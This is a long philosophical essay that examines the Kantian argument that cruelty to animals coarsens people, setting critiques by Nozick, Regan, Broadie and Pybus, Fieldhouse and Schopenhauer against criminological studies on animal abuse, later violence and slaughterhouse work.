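Carruthers has since changed his views on animal minds more than his views on this argument. In *Brute Experience* (1989), he held that non-conscious pains could not be appropriate objects of sympathy. In the last chapter of his 1992 book, he tentatively said the same of animals, whose mental states he thought were non-conscious. By 1999 he was "now not so sure". In *Sympathy and subjectivity*, he argues that the most basic psychological harm is the frustration of a desire, so sympathy for an animal could be appropriate even if its pain had no conscious feel. On his web page for the book, he withholds the last chapter because it "contains errors", but gives no such warning about the chapter on character. He later extended the possible objects of sympathy to some insects and spiders in *Invertebrate Minds*.

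These changes remove one defence of John, that there is nothing in an animal to sympathise with, but they don't show that he has a duty to feel sympathy. By "appropriate" Carruthers means only that sympathy is possible. In the later essay he assumes that most animals have conscious experiences much like ours, but still denies that they have moral status.

### Cruelty as a vice in its own right

One can also condemn John without asking what kindness is for, if one judges his act by the virtues and vices it involves. This is the approach of virtue ethics, which most philosophers trace back to Aristotle. In *Virtue Ethics and the Treatment of Animals*, Hursthouse applies it to animals instead of appealing to consequences or to rights and duties. The reasoning can be very short. In *Applying Virtue Ethics to Our Treatment of the Other Animals*, she gives the example of someone who decides not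 to pull the cat's tail "because it's cruel", though she adds that applying the theory to current moral debates is much harder.

If cruelty is a vice regardless of its consequences, then John is cruel and acts wrongly, however well he treats people and whether or not his culture keeps pets. Most people want this verdict, and reaching it requires no prediction about John or appeal to a contract.

Someone who argues this way may not be able to go on denying that animals have moral status. Throwing darts at a cat is cruel, unlike throwing them at a cork board, and the obvious difference is that the cat suffers. If John's indifference is a vice because the cat's suffering is a reason to stop, then the suffering matters independently of anyone's character, which is very close to saying that the cat matters for its own sake.

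One could resist this by saying that cruelty is a vice because a cruel person lives a worse life, which needs no claim about the cat's status. But this moves the view towards the duty-to-self version, and it makes the harm to John's own life the main thing wrong with what happens in his basement. One could also point to vices that concern things without moral status. Carruthers says that killing an animal may be wasteful in the way that cutting down an oak for no reason is wasteful, and few people think that the oak has been wronged. But waste is a different fault from cruelty, because the person who fells the oak doesn't ignore any suffering.

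So the virtue-ethical form doesn't need the premise that animals lack moral status, and it is easier to defend without it. Someone who drops the premise can still call John cruel, and can add that he wrongs the animals. But she gives up the idea of an as-if right, since she now protects the animals at least partly for their own sake. A virtue ethicist might prefer not to discuss status at all, and she probably doesn't have to in the case of the cat's tail. It is harder to avoid the facts about the animal in the case of the crab, which may or may not feel pain. Whether boiling it alive hurts it depends on the crab, although a cook who doesn't care either way may already be callous.

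## The charge of inconsistency

According to the coarsening argument, a man who beats his dog does not wrong the dog, but beating it makes him a worse person. Several critics think these two claims are hard to reconcile. They ask why beating the dog should affect the man's character if nothing about the dog makes it wrong to beat it.

### Nozick's question

Nozick gives the best-known version of this objection in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), while arguing that animals count for something. He imagines someone who feels like snapping her fingers to some music but knows that, through a strange causal connection, the snap will kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owns. Some people would say that snapping them is wrong because such acts brutalise those who commit them and make them more likely to kill other people for pleasure. Nozick calls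 this a "moral spillover", and he remarks that things would be different for a person who knew that she was the last one on earth.

Nozick doesn't see why killing animals would make someone more likely to kill people, if it is all right in itself to do anything to an animal for any reason and she keeps the line between animals and people clearly in mind. Someone who enjoys hitting a baseball squarely with a bat is not much more likely to hit a person's head with it, because he understands that people differ from baseballs. Nozick also asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. Other people with knives are the right comparison because having a knife to hand makes it easier for anyone to kill.

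He concedes that whether spillover takes place is "an empirical question". He claims only that spillover would be puzzling, at least among sophisticated readers who can draw distinctions and act on them. This is a large concession, because an effect can be real before anyone can explain it, just as sailors knew that lemons prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C.

The baseball example is also easy to answer. A baseball doesn't cry out or try to get away, so the batter has no reluctance to overcome. A cat does both. But then the defender has to say why a cat's cries should affect anyone's character if the cat has no moral status, and there seem to be two possible answers:

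- The cries are signs of pain, pain matters, and a person who learns to ignore it becomes worse. But if the cat's pain matters in this way, then the cat matters for its own sake, and people owe it direct duties.
- The cries only remind people of something that matters, namely human pain, and a cruel person becomes worse because he confuses the two. But then he needs to think more clearly about the difference, and there is no need for him to be kind to cats.

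Whichever answer the defender gives, an as-if right for the cat looks like the wrong conclusion.

### Whether the suffering has to matter for its own sake

Regan gives a version of the argument that pain matters directly in *The Case for Animal Rights*, in pages that the Japanese blog ネコと倫理学 (2021) ("Cats and Ethics") reprints with a translation. He begins with human beings whom he calls "moral patients", such as young children and some disabled people, who can suffer but cannot act on moral principles. On Kant's principles, Regan says, they must count as things. "Moral agents" are people who can act on such principles. His argument goes roughly like this:

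1. A sadist who enjoys tormenting moral patients will move on to moral agents only if both react to it in similar ways. If patients on the rack gave no sign of pain, he would have no reason to expect that the rack would produce the suffering he enjoys in agents.
2. If they react in similar ways, it is reasonable to believe that they suffer in similar ways.
3. Causing a moral agent gratuitous suffering breaches a duty to that agent, as Kant accepts.
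4. So causing a moral patient the same suffering breaches a duty to that patient.

Kant could object that only moral agents can follow the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality. Regan calls this "true but irrelevant", because the issue is suffering, which moral agents and human moral patients can both undergo. He then applies the same reasoning to animals that are like these patients in the relevant respects.

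The first two steps are plausible, and Kant already grants that dogs feel pain. But step 4 follows only if the duty to the agent rests on her suffering, and Kant thinks it rests on her rational nature. The similarity that explains why a habit carries over need not be what makes the later act wrong. A boy who teaches himself to pick the lock on his own front door may go on to burgle his neighbours, and he can do so only because their locks are like his. But burglary is wrong because the house belongs to someone else, so he wrongs nobody by opening his own door.

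Admittedly, suffering is a much better candidate than a lock for what makes an act wrong. Most people would say that torture is wrong largely because it hurts, and they will find Regan's conclusion convincing. But they could have reached it by comparing the suffering of agents with that of patients, without mentioning sadists, so the facts about how cruelty carries over add very little. Kant may well be mistaken about why torture is wrong, but that would not make him inconsistent.

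A man who beats a whimpering dog usually has to override some pity, and a critic might instead argue that this makes him worse only if pity shows him a real reason to stop. But overriding pity for dogs could be dangerous to people even if a dog's pain gave nobody a claim. Pity could work like a smoke alarm that also goes off when someone burns toast. If a man disconnects the alarm every morning while he makes breakfast, he will eventually forget to reconnect it, and a real fire may kill him. The critic will reply that the man should learn to feel pity only for people.

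### Whether clearer thinking would be enough

Kant is especially open to this reply because he says that people who think they owe something to their animals are mistaken. Fieldhouse (2004), in *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics*, argues that if a mistake leads people to connect animal suffering with human suffering, it would be better to train them not to make that mistake. She calls Kant's theory "damage control, rather than prevention". She also reports a similar argument by James Skidmore that sympathy for animals can distract people from their duties to each other, so someone who holds Kant's view should want people to sympathize with persons but not with animals. Skidmore thinks people can do this, since some feel acute sympathy even for embryos while others feel none, depending on their moral beliefs.

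The trouble with this reply is that the mistake Kant describes is a belief, and pity doesn't depend on it. A man can stop believing he owes his dog anything and still pity it when it whimpers. He isn't confused about the dog, which really is in pain. Kant himself did not hold the mistaken belief, but he still thought cruelty to animals hardens people.

Habits and feelings seem to respond more to how a being looks and behaves than to what people believe about its status. Cinema audiences wince when an actor pretends to break a finger, though everyone knows he is unhurt. Driving instructors make learners signal before every turn, even on an empty road, because a driver who signals only when she judges it necessary will one day forget when it matters. A learner who skips the signal forms a bad habit even if she knows the road is empty. If Broadie and Pybus are right that Kant likens animals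 to people only because animals behave as if they had human psychological states, then habits would respond to that likeness.

This suggests a different explanation of why the baseball player doesn't hit people's heads with his bat. Nozick attributes this to the player's understanding, but that may play no part, and the reason may be that a baseball never aroused the player's pity. The example cannot show which explanation is right, because a baseball both lacks moral status and shows no sign of pain. Skidmore's example has a similar weakness. An embryo doesn't whimper or struggle, so people who feel nothing for embryos have no strong reaction to overcome. It is much harder for beliefs to govern feelings toward a dog, which can whimper and struggle.

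However, the comparison with driving suggests that spillover is a milder effect than Nozick had in mind. A driver can forget to signal, but hardly anyone beats a person to death without thinking. Thoughtless unkindness is more common, such as keeping somebody in pain waiting or no longer listening to a sick relative's complaints. If cruelty to animals affects people through habit, it should show up mostly in this kind of conduct, and a low murder rate among butchers would be weak evidence against spillover.

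People can also train their feelings to be selective. A surgeon who cuts into living bodies every day may be gentle with her patients, and Carruthers says much the same about how butchers treat their families. So Skidmore is probably right that some people can hurt animals without becoming hard towards people. But they don't acquire this ability just by thinking clearly. Someone who wanted to stop pitying dogs would presumably have to get used to their yelping. This might also dull her to people's cries, which is the damage Kant feared, and she would find out only by taking the risk.

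Skidmore also objects that not everyone would take the risk seriously, or need to. According to Fieldhouse, he argues that if cruelty to animals hardened only some people, only they would have a duty to avoid it, and everyone else could treat animals as they pleased. The duty would bind everybody only if cruelty almost always hardened almost everyone. Fieldhouse doubts that it does, and mentions that bullfighting is popular in Spain but there is no evidence that Spaniards are more brutal to each other than other people are. This is not strong evidence either way, because most Spaniards don't fight bulls and countries differ in many other respects.

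A general rule can rest on a weaker connection than Skidmore asks for. The law forbids drunk driving even for drivers who would get home safely, because neither they nor the police can be sure of that beforehand. People are probably no better at judging whether cruelty is hardening them, especially since a hardened person may not notice or mind. A community could therefore have good reason to forbid everyone to be cruel to animals. But Skidmore's objection succeeds against a purely causal account of one person's duty. On that account, a man who knew that nothing he did to animals would affect how he treated people would have no reason to be kind to animals except respect for the general rule.

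Fieldhouse adds a case in which both duty and sympathy are at stake. A medical researcher must injure and poison animals to benefit mankind. If he can unlearn his sympathy for animals but keep his sympathy for people, cruelty doesn't have to harden anyone. If he can't, his work damages his sympathy for people, and the theory seems to forbid medical research that makes animals suffer.

The experimenter may have a third choice, which is to keep feeling sympathy and act on it where the experiment allows, by giving painkillers and using as few animals as he can. Someone who hurts an animal reluctantly, for a serious purpose, might develop different habits from someone who hurts it for fun. This would explain why Kant treats vivisection more leniently than cruelty for sport. But it doesn't fit his remark about doctors and juries, which implies that a good purpose isn't enough to keep people from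 hardening.

### Using animals and maltreating them

Broadie and Pybus bring a different charge. They think that Kant's argument, if it worked at all, would forbid far too much:

1. Kant claims that people who maltreat animals come to treat rationality, in themselves or in others, merely as a means.
2. But he classes animals as things, and things are exactly what people should use as means.
3. So his claim is really that using certain things as means leads people to use human beings as means.
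4. He can't restrict this claim to animals, because the only morally relevant feature that could distinguish them from other things is rationality, which they lack.
5. So he would have to say that people ought never to use anything as a means.

If so, a carpenter would have an indirect duty not to use his hammer. Broadie and Pybus call this absurd and point out that it also conflicts with Kant's own "imperative of skill", which requires people to take the means to their ends.

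Regan, who himself rejects Kant's view of animals, replied to Broadie and Pybus in 1976. He says they wrongly assume that Kant takes maltreating an animal and using it as a means to be "the same or logically equivalent concepts" (quoted in their 1978 response). Kant allows people to use animals, for example to carry loads, and forbids only maltreating them. Regan's example, which he repeats in his book, is a blind man who uses a guide dog but treats it with love and devotion. As Broadie and Pybus summarise his reading, people have an indirect duty not to maltreat animals because anyone who maltreats them treats, or risks treating, rationality as a mere means.

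Regan is clearly right about what Kant permits, and without the move from "maltreat" to "use" the argument can't get past step 2. But Fieldhouse points out that Regan's reply leaves open the main question of what counts as maltreating an animal. Maltreatment can't just mean using the animal, for the reason Regan gives. It also can't mean using the animal immorally, because the argument is supposed to explain why some uses are immoral.

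In his book, Regan suggests an answer that treats animals like any other useful thing. He says that on Kant's view an animal's nature is to serve human purposes, so people maltreat it when they make it less useful to them. This can't be what Kant means. A carter who whips his horse so that it pulls harder makes it more useful, at least for the moment, while an owner who spoils his sheepdog until it won't work makes it less useful, yet Kant would surely condemn the carter before the owner. The old dog in Kant's example is also no longer useful, so on this account nobody could maltreat it.

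Fieldhouse does better by returning to Kant's distinction between vivisection and cruelty for sport. She concludes that maltreating an animal means treating it with unnecessary cruelty, where necessity probably depends on people's duties to each other. This definition fits most of what Kant forbids, but it fits less well with his condemnation of the man who shoots his dog, because the shot may be painless and the fault is ingratitude. Kant probably needs a broader notion of maltreatment that includes any treatment that would show a serious vice if the animal were a person.

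Broadie and Pybus could still appeal to step 4. We can be cruel to animals but not to hammers because animals suffer, and for Kant suffering without rationality gives a being no moral status. But a feature can affect what people should do without giving anything moral status. In Broadie and Pybus's own example, a man who borrows a book on condition that he return it undamaged has a duty not to damage it, though he may scribble in his own copy. The duty comes from what he owes the lender, since the two books could be identical. Likewise, dogs suffer and hammers don't, and that difference could matter because of what ignoring a dog's suffering does to people.

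The critics suspect that Kant saw the difficulty and introduced the analogy between animals and people to escape it. They think the analogy fails because the lectures say that animals and people act from the same principles, while Kant's *Groundwork* says that only rational beings can act on principles. The two statements sound contradictory, but the *Groundwork* is about acting on an idea of a law, while "principles" in the students' notes may mean only drives, such as a wolf's attachment to her cubs.

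Fieldhouse also uses the example of lying to answer their complaint that Kant cannot base a duty on human psychology. Kant thinks lying is wrong, but lying is possible only among beings who can communicate and express themselves falsely, and those are facts about a particular kind of creature. For animals, the principle could be that one should not do things that tend to harm one's ability to behave morally. That principle doesn't mention human beings, and psychology is needed only to determine which things have this effect. The answer seems sufficient, though it means that Kant's rules about animals would not hold for rational beings whom cruelty did not harden.

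### Bad training that wrongs nothing

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Nozick's objection as the claim that, unless harming an animal is wrong in itself, it is hard to see why doing so would lead people to do other things that are wrong. The objection assumes that an act can make people behave badly only if the act is already wrong, but there are many exceptions. For example, staying up all night wrongs nobody, but it makes many people short-tempered with their children.

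Regan gives an example closer to the case of animals, in which an angry child breaks his crayons. He does not wrong the crayons, but his parents have good reason to stop him. He may regret having nothing to draw with and, more seriously, he may come to lash out at people if he keeps giving in to his temper. Regan accepts that Kant can explain what is bad about the child's behaviour without giving the crayons any moral status, and that Kant can explain what is bad about cruelty to animals in the same way without contradicting himself.

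The example shows that an act can be bad training without being wrong in itself, but not that cruelty to animals is bad training in the same way. The child is practising giving in to anger, which he could do just as well by kicking a wall. A boy who calmly pulls the legs off a frog need not be angry. If he is practising anything, it is ignoring signs of pain, and Nozick wanted someone to explain whether ignoring a frog's pain prepares him to ignore a person's.

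So the charge does not establish a contradiction. To show one, a critic would have to assume that cruelty can harden people only through whatever makes it wrong, and a defender has no reason to accept this. But the defender does need to explain why hurting beings without moral status should affect how people treat beings that have it. The explanation from habit is a reasonable start, but it is a guess about human psychology, and it fails unless people who get used to animals' pain tend to become less responsive to each other's.

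Even if they do, the explanation may not cover every case in which people feel that animals need protection. The woman in Nozick's example neither sees nor hears the cows, and snapping her fingers is nothing like killing. If habits form in response to looks and sounds, it is hard to see what bad habit she could be forming. A defender might say that she hardens herself by disregarding distant suffering that she knows about. That may be so when the cows die in pain, but Nozick also considers a version in which they die instantly and painlessly. In that version, the defender would probably have to appeal to some other fault, such as wastefulness, or accept that the coarsening argument gives the woman no reason not to snap her fingers.

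Someone who decides that no good explanation is available still has to choose which belief to give up, because showing that two beliefs conflict doesn't show which is false. Nozick makes this point about a related example, in which a man can enjoy swinging his bat only by smashing a cow's skull. A reader who can find no difference between swinging the bat and eating meat might decide that swinging the bat is all right. Likewise, a person who came to believe that cruelty to animals never spills over into how people treat each other could conclude either that animals matter for their own sake, as Nozick does, or that torturing a cat was never wrong.

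## Whether cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people

Testing the causal version of the coarsening argument would require knowing how a person who hurt animals would have treated people if he had left the animals alone, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually find that people who hurt animals also hurt people more often than others do, but this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. People with yellow-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than other people, but scrubbing off the stains wouldn't prevent it, because smoking causes both the stains and the cancer.

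At least three explanations could account for a correlation between the two kinds of cruelty:

- **Training.** A boy who torments cats gets used to cries of pain, and later finds it easier to ignore or enjoy the pain of people.
- **A shared trait.** The boy was callous to begin with, and he hurts cats and people for the same reason.
- **A violent home.** The boy's father beats him, and he takes it out on the cat and later on his classmates.

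The causal version of the argument is right only if being cruel to animals trains a person to be cruel to people. If a shared trait or a violent home explained the whole correlation between the two, stopping a boy from tormenting cats would spare the cats but make nobody else safer. All three explanations could be partly true.

*An Evaluative Review of Theories Related to Animal Cruelty* (2014) describes two dominant theories in criminology. The "violence graduation hypothesis" is that people move on from animals to human victims. The "deviance generalization hypothesis" is that cruelty to animals is one of many kinds of antisocial behaviour that tend to occur together. The graduation hypothesis owes much to the psychiatrist John Macdonald, who proposed in 1963 that cruelty to animals, fire-setting and bed-wetting were early signs of extreme violence. He thought that cruelty to animals dulled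 a child to the consequences of aggression and let him practise it. But when Macdonald compared violent with non-violent psychiatric patients in 1968, he could not confirm that the violent ones were more likely to have abused animals.

### Which comes first

If people progress from abusing animals to abusing people, the offences against animals should usually come first. Arluke, Levin, Luke and Ascione checked this in 1999 by comparing the criminal records of 153 people who had abused animals with those of 153 other people. The cases came from the files of the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (MSPCA), a charity that investigates cruelty. According to the MSPCA's *About the Link*, 70 per cent of the abusers had committed other crimes. They were five times as likely as the comparison group to commit violence against people, four times as likely to commit property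 crimes, and three times as likely to commit drunken or disorderly offences.

Abuse of animals was no more likely to come before violence against people than after it, which does not fit the idea that abusers graduate from animals to people. Campaigners had expected otherwise. Animal People's *Animal /child abuse* (1997), an early newspaper account, reported that the crimes against animals "usually preceded" those against people, but the published paper does not support this. The same account reported that 38 per cent of the abusers had a violent crime on record, which means that most did not.

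But criminal records show when the authorities caught someone, which may be long after he started. A man whose first recorded offence is an assault at twenty-five may have been tormenting cats at ten. Animal People also reported that only 15 per cent of the alleged abuse in these cases went to court. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that adults progress from abusing dogs to attacking people, but it is much weaker evidence against Locke's worry about what children learn from treating birds roughly.

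Even some organisations with reason to stress the connection no longer treat graduation from animals to people as the usual pattern. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animal Cruelty’s Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) warns that cruelty to animals at home is a sign that others in the household may be in danger. But it adds that most research treats such cruelty as one of several antisocial behaviours that a person may engage in at the same time or over a lifetime.

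### Violence or crime in general

If cruelty to animals trains people to be cruel to each other, it seems that it should also predict violence better than it predicts theft. The criminologist Glenn Walters tested this in 2013 with two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The first covered 14 studies that compared violent with non-violent prisoners and patients, and found that the violent ones were more likely to have been cruel to animals. But the studies had not accounted for other differences between the two groups. The second covered five other studies and found that, in male and mixed samples, cruelty to animals was linked as closely to non-violent offending as to violent offending.

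Five studies are not many, but the result makes it less likely that hurting animals is practice for violence in particular. It is weaker evidence against the coarsening argument, which is about treating people badly in general, including by burgling them. Someone who has stopped caring how others feel might become readier to steal as well as to hit.

Cruelty to animals predicts so many things that its link to cruelty to people may not be causal. *Youthful animal abuse and later problem behavior outcomes* used data on 2,538 Americans from two generations of families, collected between 1977 and 2004. After adjustment for demographic differences, a history of animal abuse predicted serious offending, but also drinking, marijuana use, other drug use and what the researchers call deviant beliefs. It is hard to see how hurting animals could train people to use marijuana. A general disregard for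 rules, or a taste for risk, would more easily explain all of these outcomes.

A defender of training could reply that most of this research lumps together people who hurt an animal once and people who did it for years. Flattery's first step is about *regular* mistreatment, and *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?* makes a similar complaint about the older literature. In 1987, Felthous and Kellert reviewed 15 studies and found that ten showed no clear relationship between childhood cruelty to animals and later violence, but nine of those ten had looked at single acts of violence rather than repeated violence. Hensley and colleagues later surveyed 180 prison inmates and found that repeated animal abuse in early life was associated with repeated violence in adulthood.

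The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help decide whether cruelty to animals trains people to be cruel to each other or a shared trait causes both. A very callous boy will presumably hurt both animals and people often. The inmates were also recalling their own childhoods, and a man with a long record of violence may remember or describe his differently from a man imprisoned for fraud.

### Following young offenders

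Studies that follow the same people over time avoid part of this problem. Several use data from Pathways to Desistance, a project that followed 1,354 young people, mostly boys, after courts in Philadelphia and Phoenix found them delinquent. At the start, when they were about sixteen, interviewers asked whether they had ever physically hurt animals on purpose, not counting hunting or butchery. The researchers then recorded the offences the participants admitted to over the next seven years.

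Walters (2013) used data from 1,336 participants in *Testing the direct, indirect, and moderated effects of childhood animal cruelty*. After adjusting for age, race, sex and early behaviour problems, he found that cruelty to animals predicted violent offences and offences committed for money equally well. The relationship was weak in a later analysis of the same group. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the standardised coefficient was 0.14 both for violent offending and for property and drug offending. Cruelty to animals alone therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in later violence.

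In that analysis, the researchers also looked for what explained the relationship. Cruelty to animals still predicted offending after they adjusted for ten family factors, such as fights between the parents, drug problems and hostility towards the child. It stopped predicting offending once they adjusted for five measures of a cold and calculating character, including callousness, lack of consideration for others, and "moral disengagement", the habit of finding excuses for wrongdoing. This looks like good evidence that a shared trait lies behind both the cruelty and the offending, since among equally cold boys, those who had hurt animals did not go on to offend detectably more than those who hadn't.

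But the same figures could arise if cruelty to animals does make people violent. If tormenting cats makes a boy callous, and callousness then makes him violent, comparing only equally callous boys would hide the effect. Likewise, comparing only people of the same weight and blood pressure could make overeating look harmless to the heart. To tell whether cruelty causes callousness or results from it, one has to know which came first, and the interviewers measured both at the same time.

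*Animal cruelty and bullying* comes closer to an answer. It used the first three rounds of interviews with the project's 1,170 male participants to test whether cruelty led to a later change in how they thought, and whether that change led to more offending. Both cruelty to animals and bullying predicted more delinquency through moral disengagement, but not through impulsiveness. This is probably the best evidence for training so far. It also suggests that cruelty makes people better at making excuses, which is not quite the loss of sympathy that Kant described. A boy who has excused hurting an animal may find it easier to excuse hurting a person.

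These boys were all in trouble with the law before the study began, so the result may not apply to anyone else. A trait that the researchers did not measure could also have led a boy first to hurt animals and then, as he grew up, to make excuses.

A survey of ordinary teenagers found somewhat different results. In *Juveniles and Animal Abuse in Finland*, Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen questioned a representative sample of 5,674 pupils with an average age of about fifteen. Five per cent said they had abused an animal. These pupils were more likely to bully others and to commit non-violent offences, and they had less empathy with animals, but animal abuse was not associated with violent offending. Bullying is closer than assault to the everyday unkindness that a bad habit would probably produce. But a single survey can't show whether the pupils abused animals before they bullied anyone.

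### Violent homes

The evidence on families is mixed. *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework* describes an early study by Tapia of boys who had abused animals, in which abuse by a parent was the most common explanation. Kellert and Felthous likewise found that violent fathers and alcoholism were common in the childhoods of aggressive criminals who had been cruel to animals.

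Studies of boys already in clinics or prisons may exaggerate the role of the home. In a study of ordinary children, researchers asked the mothers of 2,232 British twins about cruelty to animals when the twins were five, seven, ten and twelve. Nine per cent of the children had been cruel at some point, but only 2.6 per cent at two or more of these ages. The odds of having been maltreated were about three times as high for the cruel children as for the others. Yet more than half of the cruel children had no history of maltreatment, so a violent home can't be the whole explanation. The low rate of repeated cruelty also suggests that most children who hurt an animal stop, which we wouldn't expect if each act made the next much easier.

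Violent homes also create a correlation between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people in a simpler way. According to *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity*, 50 to 75 per cent of women with a violent partner report that he has harmed or threatened a pet. Many of these men do it to frighten or punish the woman. A man who kicks the dog to frighten his wife is already mistreating her, so his cruelty to the dog need not have led to his cruelty to her. Such cases make cruelty to animals a useful warning sign for vets and social workers, but they don't show whether hurting an animal changes the person who does it.

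### Slaughterhouse work

A fair test of whether hurting animals trains people to be cruel to other people would randomly assign some people to hurt animals, which nobody could ethically do. Studying slaughterhouse workers is a partial substitute. They take these jobs mainly because they need the money, so if they turn out to treat people worse, a trait that leads to both kinds of cruelty is a less likely explanation. Such studies also come closest to answering Nozick's question about whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around.

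Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009) examined 581 non-metropolitan US counties between 1994 and 2002. They found that arrest rates rose with slaughterhouse employment, both for crime overall and for violent crimes, rape and other sex offences. Comparable manufacturing industries did not show the same pattern. This comparison, which resembles Nozick's, is the study's strength. If low pay, dangerous work or an influx of young men were enough to explain the arrests, other factories with these features should have had a similar effect.

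But the researchers had figures for counties, not for individual workers. Suppose a slaughterhouse opens in a county of 20,000 people and employs 1,000 of them, and arrests then rise from 400 a year to 450. The extra 50 arrests could be of slaughterhouse workers, people who came looking for work and didn't get it, or teenagers whose parents now work nights. The county's total would be the same in each case. Inferring what individuals did from the average for their area is called the ecological fallacy. Arrests also depend on how many police officers a county employs and whom they watch, and police may watch newcomers closely in a town that distrusts them.

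Even if slaughterhouse workers committed the extra crimes, killing animals might not be the reason. Many of these workers never kill anything and spend their shifts cutting or packing meat. Before blaming the killing, one would want to know whether the workers who stun and bleed the animals behave worse than those who pack meat, and whether they behaved differently before they took the job.

In a systematic review of 14 studies, Slade and Alleyne report that slaughterhouse workers have poorer mental health than comparison groups, with more depression in particular. They also find some evidence of a connection between slaughterhouse work and both antisocial behaviour in general and sexual offending, but no support for a connection with violent crime. This is hard to reconcile with the violent-crime arrests that Fitzgerald and her colleagues found, and Slade and Alleyne call for more rigorous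 research.

The depression among slaughterhouse workers may matter as much as the crime, because Kant assumed that butchers stop feeling, and a worker who lies awake over what he did that day evidently still feels. Distress can also make a person harder to live with, but the remedy then might be shorter shifts or counselling, and a worker who recovered would be no danger to anyone. So Nozick's question doesn't have a clear answer yet. The evidence gives some reason to worry about slaughterhouse towns, but very little reason to think that an individual butcher is more likely than his neighbours to kill someone.

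Slaughter is a poor test of cruelty in the ordinary sense. A slaughterhouse worker kills because it is his job, in a place where everyone treats it as normal, and he may dislike it, whereas a boy who burns a cat does it because he wants to. Finding no effect on slaughterhouse workers would be evidence against Kant's remark about juries, but it would leave open whether burning cats makes boys crueler to people.

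### Teaching kindness

Researchers can ethically test whether teaching some children to be kind to animals makes them kinder to people, as Locke and Kant expected.

The psychologist Frank Ascione, one of the four researchers on the Massachusetts study, published an early trial in 1992. Over a school year, some American elementary school classes had lessons on the humane treatment of animals, while others had their usual lessons. The programme improved attitudes towards animals, more clearly among the older children, and there were signs that it also raised their scores on a questionnaire about empathy with people. Ascione and Weber followed up the fourth-graders, aged nine or ten, and reported in 1996 that the benefits were still visible a year later.

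These results are encouraging, and they have an advantage over studies that compare prisoners, because the children did not choose which lessons to attend. But a questionnaire is a weak measure of kindness. A child who has heard for a year that caring is good knows which answers the teacher would like, and may still be unkind in the playground. Lessons of this kind also tend to cover sharing, fairness and other people's feelings, so any improvement may come from those parts and not from the parts about animals. A better trial would give a second group the same lessons with people in place of animals, and would have observers record how the children behaved without knowing which lessons each child had attended.

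Even a perfect trial of this kind would support only one half of Kant's claim, namely that kindness to animals makes people kinder to each other. Caring for rabbits could make children gentler with each other even if tormenting rabbits did not make them rougher. A positive result would therefore be a reason to keep a class rabbit, but not yet a reason to think that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people.

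### How much each version depends on the evidence

This evidence bears most directly on the causal version of the argument. At present, it suggests that training may contribute slightly to the correlation, mainly among boys who are already in trouble, and that a shared trait probably explains more of it. Whether such a small and uncertain effect justifies a prohibition depends on what people would have to give up. Torturing a cat for fun achieves nothing worth having, so even a slight risk to other people might be reason enough to forbid it. Meat, leather and medical research are worth a good deal to many people, and a risk of the same size would hardly justify giving them up.

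The duty-to-self version depends on whether cruelty dulls sympathy. Arrest records measure this only very indirectly, since a man can lose much of his sympathy and never break the law. The Pathways interviews did measure callousness, but they don't show whether hurting animals made the boys callous. Studies that track sympathy from early childhood, before and after children first hurt an animal, would be more useful to a defender than further surveys of prisoners.

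The finding of a shared trait weakens the causal version, but it is evidence for the single vice of cruelty that Carruthers's form of the expressive version relies on. The evidence is rather thin, though, because the relationship is so weak that a great many people could be cruel to animals and pose no danger to other people. Cases like that of John and his basement may therefore be less unusual than Carruthers's defenders would like.

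Someone who holds that cruelty is a vice in its own right doesn't need any of these studies.

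## The charge that the argument demeans the beings it protects

Some critics would reject the coarsening argument even if every study had supported Kant and tormenting dogs reliably made people cruel to each other, because they think it gives an insulting reason for leaving the dog alone. They have at least three complaints. The argument may demean the dog by treating it as something for people to practise on. It may give the wrong kind of reason, since torturing a dog seems to be wrong because of what happens to the dog. And it may demean people by assuming that they can't tell a dog from a person.

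### Schopenhauer and the practice dummy

Arthur Schopenhauer made the first complaint in *On the Basis of Morality*, about forty years after Kant published the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant had claimed that beings without reason are things, which people may treat merely as means, and that cruelty to animals breaches a man's duty to himself because it deadens his sympathy. Schopenhauer says it follows from these two claims that we should pity animals only for practice. In the translation that Baranzke quotes, animals become the "pathological phantom for the purpose of practicing sympathy for human beings". "Pathological" probably has Kant's sense of belonging to feeling, and a "phantom" was a dummy used in medical training. On this view, a man's kindness to his dog is like a student midwife's care with a training dummy, which matters only because of the women she will attend later.

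Wolf (1998), in *Willensmetaphysik und Tierethik*, says that Schopenhauer caricatured Kant's argument, and the attack does seem unfair in two ways. The sentence Schopenhauer quotes is about losing a sympathy people already have, which is a reason to avoid cruelty but not to seek out animals to pity. Kant also forbids cruelty for sport and making animals work beyond what they can bear, yet Schopenhauer claims that Kant's morality permits bullfights and whipping animals to death while they are harnessed to loaded quarry carts.

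Schopenhauer's own rules are not much more generous than Kant's. He thought the capacity to suffer grows with intelligence, so people in the cold North would suffer more without meat than animals suffer from a quick death, which he wanted to ease with chloroform. Wolf objects that people with plenty of plants to eat could talk themselves into eating meat on the same grounds. Kant also allows people to kill animals if they do it quickly and painlessly, so a pig would fare about equally well under either philosopher. They disagree mainly about why it should be treated decently.

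Schopenhauer's reason is that animals have claims of their own. Puryear, in *Schopenhauer on the Rights of Animals*, reconstructs his view roughly like this:

1. To wrong a being is to stop its will from getting what it wants, from a motive that ranks one's own good above that being's good.
2. Many animals have a will in this sense.
3. So people can wrong many animals.
4. A being has a claim against others if there are things they cannot do to it without wronging it.
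5. So many animals have claims, and therefore rights.

"Will" here means wanting and striving, not Kant's capacity to act on principles. Schopenhauer thinks we know perfectly well that an animal wants to live and to be comfortable. Puryear adds that a person who thwarts an animal does not wrong it if there would otherwise have been more suffering overall, which explains the permission to eat meat.

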